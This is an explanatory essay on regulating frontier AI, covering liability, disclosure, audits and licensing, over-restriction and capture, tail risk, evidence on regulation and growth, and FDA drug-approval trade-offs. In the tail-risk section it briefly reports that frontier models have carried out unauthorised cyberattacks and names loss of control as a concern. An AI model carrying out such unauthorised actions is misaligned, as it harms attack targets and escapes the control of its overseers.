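# Over-restriction, Regulatory Capture and Tail Risk in the Regulation of AI

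## What regulation is for and how it can go wrong

A state regulates by making and enforcing rules that change what firms and individuals do. Governments regulate because buyers often cannot judge what they are buying, monopolists can overcharge, and some activities injure people who never agreed to take part in them. Economists call these injuries external harms, and preventing them is the main argument for regulating frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

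Even when there is a good reason to regulate, rules can forbid too much, serve the firms they should restrain, or fail because the agency in charge lacks the knowledge or staff to apply them.

### External harm

Suppose a chemical plant stands upstream of a fishing town. A $1 million safety valve would prevent a spill that is otherwise certain and would cost the plant $200,000 in lost product and the town $5 million in lost catches. Installing the valve would save the plant and the town $4.2 million overall, but an owner who counts only the plant's losses saves $800,000 by leaving it out.

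The same reasoning holds when the accident is only possible. Let x be what the firm spends on prevention and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each further dollar. Let L be the firm's own loss and E the loss to outsiders. The firm minimises x + p(x)L, so it stops spending when one more dollar would lower its own expected loss by less than a dollar. Minimising the total loss to society, x + p(x)(L + E), requires more prevention than the firm chooses, and the shortfall grows with E. The town could in principle pay the plant to fit the valve, but thousands of potential victims cannot make such a bargain when they do not know who they are.

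Competition can make matters worse, since a careful firm bears costs that its rivals avoid. Competition for staff may have the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the frontier developer Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, reports that recruits often choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that rival companies adopt the practice once a few of those recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and calls for legislation, so he does not treat reputation as enough.

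### Four instruments, from after the harm to before it

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, comes last. If the plant must pay the town's $5 million, the owner will fit the valve even if no official knows such valves exist. But victims must prove who caused the damage, and a firm that could not pay for it (lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof) has too little reason to take care. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two liability bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking incidents.

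Disclosure rules require a firm to publish or report what it knows, whether before any harm occurs, as with safety plans and test results, or afterwards, as with incident reports. Disclosure gives customers, courts and legislators information they can act on, though it doesn't prevent harm by itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take this approach by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). According to Tam's *United States*, California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027.

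In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer's practices and claims meet a standard. This addresses the obvious objection to disclosure, that the firm is reporting on itself. Audits usually recur while a firm operates, though a law can also require one before a release. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

Licensing applies earliest, since a firm must get permission before it develops or releases a product, and the authority can refuse. Airliners and medicines are licensed this way, and several current proposals would give a government agency similar powers over AI models.

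Real laws mix these instruments. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and notes that these categories easily overlap. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a June 2026 bill that Crowell & Moring describe, combines incident reports and independent audits with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need a licence to begin.

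### Four ways of failing

Over-restriction occurs when rules prevent or delay benefits that outweigh the harm the rules avert. Under-restriction leaves in place harm that a rule could have averted with a smaller loss. Regulatory capture and mismanagement can each cause either result.

Guha and colleagues give an example of over-restriction narrowly avoided. In 2010 a company announced the first life form to come "out of a computer", Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would soon build pathogens at home. Some wanted to restrict access to the science. The feared attacks did not come, and a later Wilson Center study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Strict rules would have slowed research with little visible benefit. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rare harm would probably not occur within a dozen years even if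 the danger were real. Guha and colleagues write that the movement proved benign "at least for the moment". They also doubted that chatbots added much to what a would-be attacker could find in a library, but they were writing about the models of 2023.

Ramzanali and Lenhart cite American privacy law as an example of too little restriction. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed that there should be no secret databases and that people should be able to see and correct their own records. Congress wrote those principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. Rules for private companies then came piecemeal, in response to scandals. For example, a 1988 law protects video rental histories because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Data brokers and online platforms grew in areas that these rules didn't cover.

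Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Scholars disagree about how this happens, and it is hard to recognise from outside. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. Successful lobbying would produce that pattern, but so would cautious legislators copying what they knew to be workable.

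Mismanagement occurs when a regulator fails because it lacks knowledge, staff, speed or restraint, not because it has been captured. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) cites the economist Friedrich Hayek for the point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people find it hard to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

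It is hard to regulate both quickly and with restraint. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool built for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard this type of action as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rule-making.

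Capture and mismanagement both concern how well a state makes and applies its rules, which economists call regulatory quality. Regulatory quality is different from the number of rules, and the distinction matters when interpreting studies of regulation and economic growth.

### False approvals and false refusals

A regulator who decides on a product without being certain whether it is dangerous may correctly allow a safe product or block a dangerous one, or may mistakenly allow a dangerous product or block a safe one.

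| | The product is safe | The product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator approves** | Correct approval: the public gets the benefit | False approval: the public suffers the harm |
| **The regulator refuses or delays** | False refusal: the public loses the benefit | Correct refusal: the public avoids the harm |

At a given level of knowledge, a regulator can approve fewer dangerous products only by refusing more safe ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 products are safe and 100 are dangerous, and that dangerous products tend to score higher on a test. Scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The averages of the two groups are one standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's spread) apart on a weak test and two apart on a better one. The regulator refuses every product that scores above a cut-off, set either halfway between the two averages or, more strictly,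 at the average of the safe products.

| Test and cut-off | Dangerous products approved, of 100 | Safe products refused, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test, halfway cut-off | 31 | 278 |
| Weak test, strict cut-off | 16 | 450 |
| Better test, halfway cut-off | 16 | 143 |

Making the regulator stricter without improving its test halves the false approvals but also leads it to refuse 172 more safe products. The better test achieves the same safety while refusing fewer safe products than the lenient regulator did. Much of the dispute between advocates of caution and advocates of speed is about where to put the cut-off, but a better test helps both sides by reducing both false approvals and refusals of safe products.

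The right cut-off for refusing a product depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that the product is dangerous, H the net harm if the regulator approves a dangerous product, and B the benefit lost if it refuses a safe one. Refusal has the lower expected loss when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/(B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the regulator should refuse at any probability above 10%. If it is 999 times the benefit, the cut-off falls to one in a thousand, and a regulator with a weak test will refuse nearly everything, because such a test can seldom show that the probability of danger is that low.

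Tests of AI models are still weak in this sense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, finds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even how much models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the framework, a government body would develop the methods later, together with the firms whose models it would be evaluating. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for disclosure in earlier years because of the same lack of knowledge. He argues that rules written before anyone knew what form the risks would take could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

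### Tail risk and the harms at issue

A tail risk is a harm of low probability and very high severity. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve, where the extreme outcomes lie. If an accident that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without the accident.

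Four AI harms dominate the debate, and Anthropic (2026) built its proposed legislation around them. The first is biological weapons, because the abilities that speed up drug discovery could also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop. The second is attacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and the electricity grid, using models that find software flaws in large numbers. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developers' control. The fourth is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. This could bring on the other three dangers sooner and make them larger, though it injures nobody directly.

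These harms differ enormously in size. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, describes a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. As reported, the bill would let the authorities intervene only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Large industrial accidents have already done damage on that scale. Amodei also writes of weapons that could threaten millions and, at the extreme, of AI systems that could threaten humanity itself. An argument for drastic precautions against extinction does not necessarily justify the same precautions against a billion-dollar loss.

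Not everyone accepts that the probability is low. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and that is too high to call a tail risk. AP also reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so at least the milder forms of one danger have already occurred. There is no record from which to estimate how often the gravest outcomes would occur, so the figures people cite for them are personal judgements.

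As of early December 2026, US federal law has no general requirement that frontier developers test their models, undergo audits or seek permission before release. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework, under which the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The accord that company heads signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. Several bills would impose binding duties, but AP found no consensus in Congress on their core ideas or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

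Ordinary regulation often disappoints, and people disagree about whether a small chance of catastrophe justifies more of it, less, or a different kind. Amodei wants more, with tests and audits like those for aircraft and the power to block or reverse a release. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Guha and colleagues advise against a new super-agency and would first have the government learn more, through reports of adverse events and supervision of private auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress should create a new expert agency, because rules without a capable body to carry them out only add to the existing patchwork.

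## What the evidence says about regulation and economic growth

Economists have studied regulation and growth in two ways. Some compare countries to see whether those with better rules that are applied competently grow faster. Others count the rules in a single country, usually the United States, to see whether growth slows as the number rises. The two kinds of study can reach different results, because a country can have many rules and still apply them well.

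Comparisons between countries fairly consistently link better regulation with faster growth, but they don't clearly show which causes which. Studies that count regulations have produced much larger headline estimates from weaker evidence.

### Scoring the quality of rules

The World Bank's governance indicators summarise opinions. The economists who built them combined 194 measures from risk-rating agencies, think tanks, international organisations and other bodies into six scores for each country. *The Impact of Regulation on Economic Growth in Developing Countries* (Jalilian, Kirkpatrick and Parker, 2006) uses the two scores closest to regulation. The "regulatory quality" score reflects how much price controls, quantitative limits and similar interventions burden business. The "government effectiveness" score reflects the competence of civil servants, their independence from political pressure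 and the credibility of government decisions.

The statistical method treats each rating as an imperfect measure of true quality, which nobody can observe directly. In simplified form, rating = a + b × (true quality) + error, where a and b adjust for the scale that each source uses. Combining many ratings reduces the error if the sources make different mistakes, but not if they share one, for example if every agency overrates a country because its economy is booming.

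Doing Business, a World Bank report first published in 2003, relied less on opinion. Its staff studied laws and asked local lawyers how many procedures, how many days and how much money a standard task would take, such as registering a company or enforcing a contract. Djankov, McLiesh and Ramalho (2006), who all worked at the World Bank, combined the data for 135 countries into a single index in *Regulation and Growth*. They ranked the countries in seven areas, averaged the ranks and rescaled the result to run from zero to one.

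Countries could raise their score on this index by cutting procedures, waiting times and severance pay, but also by requiring companies to disclose more to investors or giving lenders stronger legal rights, so a high score does not simply mean few rules. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comparing Regulation for Domestic Firms in Different Countries*, which presents a later edition covering 183 economies, describes the project's premise as the need for good rules that are transparent and accessible to all. Many researchers used the data. The World Bank's *Research on the effects of business regulations* counted 1,578 peer-reviewed articles on how rules in the areas the index measured affect the economy.

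### Growth in countries with better scores

Jalilian and colleagues first compared average growth in income per head across 117 countries between 1980 and 2000. They used ordinary least squares, which finds the line that fits the data with the smallest squared errors. Stripped of its details, their equation is

growth = a + b × (quality score) + c × (log of investment) + other factors + error,

and b measures how much faster a country grows for each extra point of quality. It came out at 1.50 for regulatory quality alone and 1.12 for government effectiveness alone. When they added the two scores together, b ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the other factors in the equation. The World Bank scales each score so that its standard deviation across countries is about one. A country that improved by half a standard deviation on both scores would therefore grow 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points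 faster each year. At 2% annual growth, incomes double in 35 years, and at 2.75% they double in about 26.

Their second method covered 96 countries. They first used data for five-year periods to estimate the part of each country's growth that investment, schooling and starting income did not explain. Then they tested whether the quality scores explained it. The combined score had a coefficient of 0.121, or 0.101 after allowing for differences between regions, and both results were statistically significant. These coefficients are hard to convert into percentage points of growth, but they have the same sign as the first set.

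Djankov and colleagues reported a bigger difference. Between 1993 and 2002, countries in the best quarter of their index grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than countries in the worst quarter, after allowing for starting income, schooling, civil conflict and region. However, growth did not rise steadily from the worst quarter to the best. Compared with the best quarter, growth was about 1.3 points lower in the second-worst quarter but 1.9 points lower in the second-best. If each improvement in business rules raised growth by itself, the second-best quarter should have grown faster than the second-worst. Later research, using ten years of data from more than 180 countries, found a smaller gap of about 0.8 points between the countries that had improved their rules most and those that had improved them least.

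Regulation might also affect growth by changing what a country gains from trade. In *Trade, Regulations, and Growth*, Bolaky and Freund (2004) reasoned that trade makes a country richer when workers and capital move to the industries it is good at, and that rules that stop firms from opening, closing or shedding staff would block that movement. They compared income levels across up to 108 countries. In the quarter of countries with the heaviest rules on labour and on starting a business, 1% more trade relative to national income was associated with about 0.9% lower income per head, compared with about 0.4% higher income per head in the rest.

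The evidence for the negative figure is weaker than the evidence for the contrast between the two groups. When Bolaky and Freund allowed for differences between regions, trade no longer had a significant benefit even in lightly regulated countries, though the gap between the groups remained. They also looked at changes during the 1990s and again found no gain from extra trade in heavily regulated countries. Some versions of that result lost statistical significance when they included regional differences.

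### Which causes which

Rich countries can afford competent officials, so growth may lead to good regulation rather than result from it. The timing of the data makes this hard to rule out. Jalilian and colleagues used quality scores from 2000 to explain growth over the previous two decades. They defend this by showing that the scores barely changed between 1996 and 2000, but many countries rewrote their economic laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, before the scores existed. They acknowledge that they could not rigorously demonstrate causation. Djankov and colleagues have the same timing problem, since Doing Business began after the growth period they studied.

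To get around this problem, Djankov and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors assumed to affect growth only through regulation. They chose the origin of a country's legal system, its latitude, religion and language, and its starting income. Better regulation still predicted faster growth. The weakness is the assumption that these factors have no other route to growth. A legal system inherited from Britain or France affects courts, property rights and banking as well as business permits, and any of these could affect growth. Bolaky and Freund used legal origin and language as instruments for both regulation and the rule of law. When they estimated the effects of regulation, the rule of law and trade together, none was statistically significant. They concluded that the available instruments could not separate such closely related influences.

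Other institutions are therefore the most serious rival explanation. Countries with good regulators also tend to have honest courts and stable governments. Jalilian and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that regulatory quality matters as part of a wider capacity to govern, fits their results better than their claim that regulation matters most. They base that claim on the larger coefficients of their two regulatory scores. But in their second method, the four other governance scores alone explained slightly more of the differences between countries than the two regulatory scores did, 73% against 71%.

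Doing Business largely avoids the bias that comes from experts admiring successful economies. But it relies on lawyers' accounts of the official procedure, which may not match what firms go through. For example, a well-connected firm may get its permit in a day when the law allows a month.

Comparing the same country before and after a reform avoids some of these difficulties, because its history and geography stay the same. *Do Regulatory Reforms Stimulate Investment and Growth?* (Eifert, 2009) did this with Doing Business data for 2003 to 2007. In the year after one or more reforms, growth was about 0.4 percentage points faster in relatively poor countries and 0.2 points faster in relatively well-governed ones. These effects are more believable than a jump of 2.3 points, although a government that simplifies business registration may be improving other things at the same time.

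### How Doing Business ended

By the late 2010s the rankings had become political targets. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, aimed for 50th place, and Kenya set up a unit that met every two weeks to monitor its progress. In 2020 the World Bank paused the report after learning of irregularities in the data. Its review found that correct figures would have put China 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition, and that irregularities had affected Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

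The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale reported that pressure from the Bank's leadership had led staff to change China's data. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, disputed the firm's account of her role.

The irregularities came more than a decade after the 2006 growth study, so they do not overturn its results, but they show that an index built from laws and waiting times can also be manipulated. Later studies that used the affected editions need checking. The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores the rules, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how well both work in practice, and it surveys firms as well as experts. That addresses the gap between official procedure and experience, but the series is still far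 too short for studying long-run growth.

### Counting pages and restrictions

Most research on the quantity of rules concerns American federal regulation. In *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (2008; published in the Journal of Economic Growth in 2013), Dawson and Seater measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal rules in force. In their model, the slope of the economy's growth trend depends on current and past page counts. They estimated that the growth of regulation lowered annual output growth by about 2 percentage points between 1949 and 2005.

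Losing two percentage points of growth a year adds up to a large difference over six decades. The John Locke Foundation's *How big is big?* approvingly quotes the study's estimate that, if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level, annual American output would have reached $53.9 trillion by the end of 2011, instead of the actual $15.1 trillion. Reason's *Federal Regulations Have Made You 75 Percent Poorer* translates this into a median household income of $330,000 instead of $53,000.

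In *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. Their data covered 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. In their model, firms invest in better products and methods, and rules can alter how much they invest, so a small loss each year accumulates. They then simulated an economy in which the number of restrictions had stayed at its 1980 level.

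Policymakers have long cited this result. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), a chapter of the president's economic report, repeats the finding that new federal rules slowed growth by 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. It calculates that the economy would have been nearly 25% larger without those rules, a difference of about $5.4 trillion in 2024 dollars. It also reports that federal restrictions rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024.

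### Why the largest losses are hard to believe

An American output of $53.9 trillion in 2011 would have been about $170,000 per person, far more than any large economy produced. To reach it, the United States would have had to grow at more than 5% a year for six decades. Countries have sustained that pace for long periods while catching up with richer ones, when they could adopt methods already developed elsewhere, but the United States was already among the richest countries in 1949.

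The statistics are fragile as well. The data come from only one country, where many other things changed along with the page count, including energy prices, the age of the population and the share of services in the economy. Dawson and Seater's procedure allowed for up to 46 parameters (the numbers that a model estimates from the data), and their preferred productivity model used 23 to explain 57 years. A model with that many parameters can fit coincidences as well as real effects.

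Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, acknowledges this risk. When he added data up to 2016, the estimated loss of output growth fell from about 2 percentage points to 1.4, and the loss of productivity growth, meaning growth that extra capital and labour do not account for, fell from about 2 points to 1. The newer model has only 15 parameters, which is an improvement. However, the original estimates showed the damage from regulation easing during the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed sharply, while the new ones show it worsening, a bigger change than eleven more years of data should cause.

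Dawson found a second productivity slowdown after the early 2000s, when the page count was growing slowly. He suggests that the accumulated stock of rules may do more harm over time, but concedes that his model may not capture this. If both fast and slow growth in regulation can explain a slowdown, the page count explains less than it first seems to.

In *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*, a post on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn examined the working paper behind the 0.8% figure. In the paper's simulation, actual output stayed within the margin of error of output without the extra rules until 2008, when it fell clearly below during a severe recession. Chinn took this as a sign that the model could not handle the recession, since nothing suggests that regulation suddenly began to reduce output that year. He also objected that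 the White House was relying on an unpublished paper, but a journal published it in 2020.

Measuring regulation by counting words or pages assumes that they all matter equally, or at least that the differences average out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a counterexample from American banking. In a rule on electronic payments, the section that sets deadlines for investigating disputed card charges makes up 1.5% of the words but accounts for 47% of the violations. A government could delete nearly all the rest of the rule and still leave banks with much of the same work.

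### Start-ups and the decline of business dynamism

*Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) concluded that federal regulation had little or nothing to do with the decades-long decline in American business dynamism, the rate at which firms open and close and jobs appear and disappear. The study matched RegData's counts for each industry with census records of new firms and of jobs gained and lost. If regulation were holding the economy back as much as the largest estimates imply, the effect should be visible in the industries with the most rules, but heavily regulated industries had not become less dynamic than lightly regulated ones.

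The White House chapter cites an opposing study by Bailey and Thomas (2017), who found fewer start-ups and slower job creation in more regulated industries. They used RegData, as Goldschlag and Tabarrok did, so the disagreement must come largely from how the two teams compared industries and time periods. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result does not prove that regulation is harmless. Rules could make existing firms less productive without affecting how many new ones open. Goldschlag and Tabarrok also did not count state and local rules, which may matter more than federal ones for a new restaurant or building firm.

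The case against regulation is strongest for barriers to entry. Peer-reviewed comparisons between countries broadly agree that rules that keep new firms out, or shield existing ones from competition, tend to reduce growth. This finding is about those kinds of rules, not the total number of pages of regulation.

### Benefits that growth figures leave out

Suppose a safety rule costs industry $10 billion a year and prevents 2,000 deaths. If people value each life saved at $10 million, the benefit is $20 billion, twice the cost. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, may still fall, because it includes much of the lost production but hardly any of the value of the lives saved. Even a perfect estimate of how regulation affects growth would therefore not show whether a country has too much regulation.

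Estimates of the total cost of regulation often leave out its benefits. The White House chapter estimates that repealing the Biden administration's rules would add 0.29 percentage points to annual growth for 20 years. According to a footnote, this figure treats every dollar of cost as pure loss and assumes that the rules bring no market benefits, an assumption "surely violated in practice". The footnote adds that the figure also omits possible productivity gains from deregulation. The chapter's higher estimate, 0.78 points, rests on the economist Casey Mulligan's argument that agencies greatly understate the costs of their own rules. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, used its own estimates to argue that Congress should make deregulation a priority alongside tax reform.

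The White House chapter also relies on cost totals by Crain and Crain and by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns for deregulation. *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2020), a law-review article, argues that nobody can reproduce either total and that the Crains' statistical model is badly specified. An earlier version of the Crains' estimate confused the quality of regulation with its quantity. It based most of its dollar cost for American rules on the World Bank's regulatory quality scores, which reflect opinions about how well countries regulate.

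Regulation looks much better in official figures that include its benefits. *Anti-regulatory malarkey*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, cites the White House budget office's estimate that the benefits of federal regulation in 2008 were two to ten times its costs. The office drew on estimates by the agencies that wrote the rules, and those agencies have reason to present their rules favourably. The wide range also shows how uncertain the benefits are.

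### What carries over to a few AI developers

Little of this evidence applies directly to a safety rule for frontier developers. The cross-country studies cover rules that affect almost every business, such as those on registering a company, dismissing a worker or collecting a debt. These rules slow growth mainly by preventing many small firms from starting and workers from moving to better jobs. A law that applies only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue would exempt nearly all firms. But if it required a costly licence, it could still discourage the next serious challenger to the leading developers from entering the market.

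Counting restrictions is even less useful for AI laws. An AI safety law with 200 binding requirements would add less than 0.02% to the 1.1 million existing federal restrictions, so an economic model based on the total would predict almost no effect on growth. With the same number of requirements, the law could do little harm if it only required companies to document tests they already run, or a great deal if a single clause caused a one-year delay to an AI model that would have sped up medical research.

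The benefits of regulation are equally hard to find in growth data. If a rule prevented a catastrophe, the losses it averted would not appear in GDP, and its compliance costs would be the only visible effect.

The results on government effectiveness are somewhat more relevant, because they suggest that competent and predictable administration matters, and a regulator of frontier AI would need both qualities. But they describe whole governments, and a country with an excellent civil service can still set up a poor agency. Studies of individual rules, such as those for approving new medicines, are more relevant still, because researchers can trace the losses a particular delay caused and the people it protected.

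## The costs of refusing and delaying too much

Researchers know more about false refusals of medicines than of almost any other product, because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and this process leaves a dated record of trials and decisions. Studies of drug approval, a European privacy law and a French labour law suggest that strict rules can do a lot of harm, partly by keeping some products from ever reaching anyone. Whether the same is true of rules for frontier AI models depends on who suffers when a regulator approves something dangerous, and on whether anyone can stop the harm afterwards.

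### Why nobody sees the victims of delay

In 1961 and 1962 Americans learned that European mothers who had taken thalidomide, a sedative, were giving birth to deformed babies. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, recounts that the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different problem, overpriced drugs that did not work. Alarm over thalidomide built enough support for his proposals that Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments.

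If a heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year and approval takes two years longer than it needs to, about 10,000 people die who would have lived. Their death certificates list heart disease as the cause, and no family can tell whether the drug would have saved its relative. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect an inquiry, while one who delays a good drug mostly hears complaints from the company that wants to sell it. Even a conscientious agency will therefore tend to guard more carefully against false approvals than against false refusals.

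Patients can correct this to some extent when they know that a promising drug exists. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) cites public meetings at which patients and the FDA clearly weighed risks and benefits differently. But patients do not campaign for drugs that companies abandoned before the first trial.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

Before the 1962 amendments to US drug law, the FDA could block a new drug only on safety grounds and only within 180 days. The amendments removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how they tested it on people. The average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

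To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. The model projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

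He then estimated the value of the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Each year's new drugs had given buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and about $10 million a year afterwards. Because drugs stay useful for years, he added up the future losses, discounted at 10% a year, and got $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

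He weighed this against the money that buyers no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He estimated the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year on sale. Overall, he estimated a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, similar to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

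Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek* in 1973. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile, described a loss of $300–400 million a year as the cost of preventable sickness and death. In his 1973 article, however, Peltzman based the loss on what people were willing to pay for drugs and did not count illnesses or deaths.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the same journal, and the study is open to challenge on several points. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions, but it rests on only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain is better evidence that the law mattered. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. If scientists everywhere had been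 running out of ideas, both countries should have been affected.

Peltzman's estimate of waste is less convincing, because he assumes that doctors and patients can tell from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor cannot see which patient a drug has saved from a heart attack, so regulators ask for controlled trials. Peltzman did compare his results with the judgements of hospitals, state expert panels and the American Medical Association, and kept his conclusion. But he left the amendments' effects on drug safety out of the article, so the net loss he calculated omits a benefit that Congress cared about.

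More recent evidence also suggests that easing drug regulation can do more good than harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper, finds that after regulators lowered barriers to generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing medicines) around 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. This discouraged innovation, but consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost. The paper also finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. A pandemic is an unusually favourable case for speed, since every month of delay leads to many deaths.

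### A different threshold for each disease

The FDA usually sets its standard of evidence so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what percentage would do the least total harm to patients. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the probability that a drug works with the harm from each possible mistake. Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 version sets out the steps.

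A trial compares n patients who take the drug with n who take a placebo or the existing treatment. Statisticians convert the difference between the groups into a score. If the drug is useless, the score varies around zero, with a standard deviation of one. If it works, the score varies around a higher number, d, which grows with the square root of n. The regulator approves the drug if the score exceeds a cut-off. The usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval.

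Each mistake then needs a cost. Let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from refusing a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured both on a scale from zero (no loss of health) to one (death), using American health statistics for 2010:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease),

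where a year counts for more if the disability is worse. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general gives c₁ = 0.07. Refusing a working drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

If a new drug has an even chance of working, the expected harm per patient is

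½ × c₁ × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½ × c₂ × (chance of refusing a working drug),

plus the harm from the trial itself. The cut-off that minimises this total is

d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d.

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is halfway between the averages for useless and working drugs. The best cut-off is lower for more severe diseases.

The calculation also determines the size of the trial. A larger trial separates good drugs from bad ones more reliably, but it exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and makes everyone else wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each additional patient per group adds 0.004% of the harm of refusing a working drug. With 1,027 patients per group, the delay therefore does about 4% as much harm as a refusal. For a very deadly disease, it is better to run a smaller trial and accept more uncertainty.

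These are some of their results for 25 major causes of death:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
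| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

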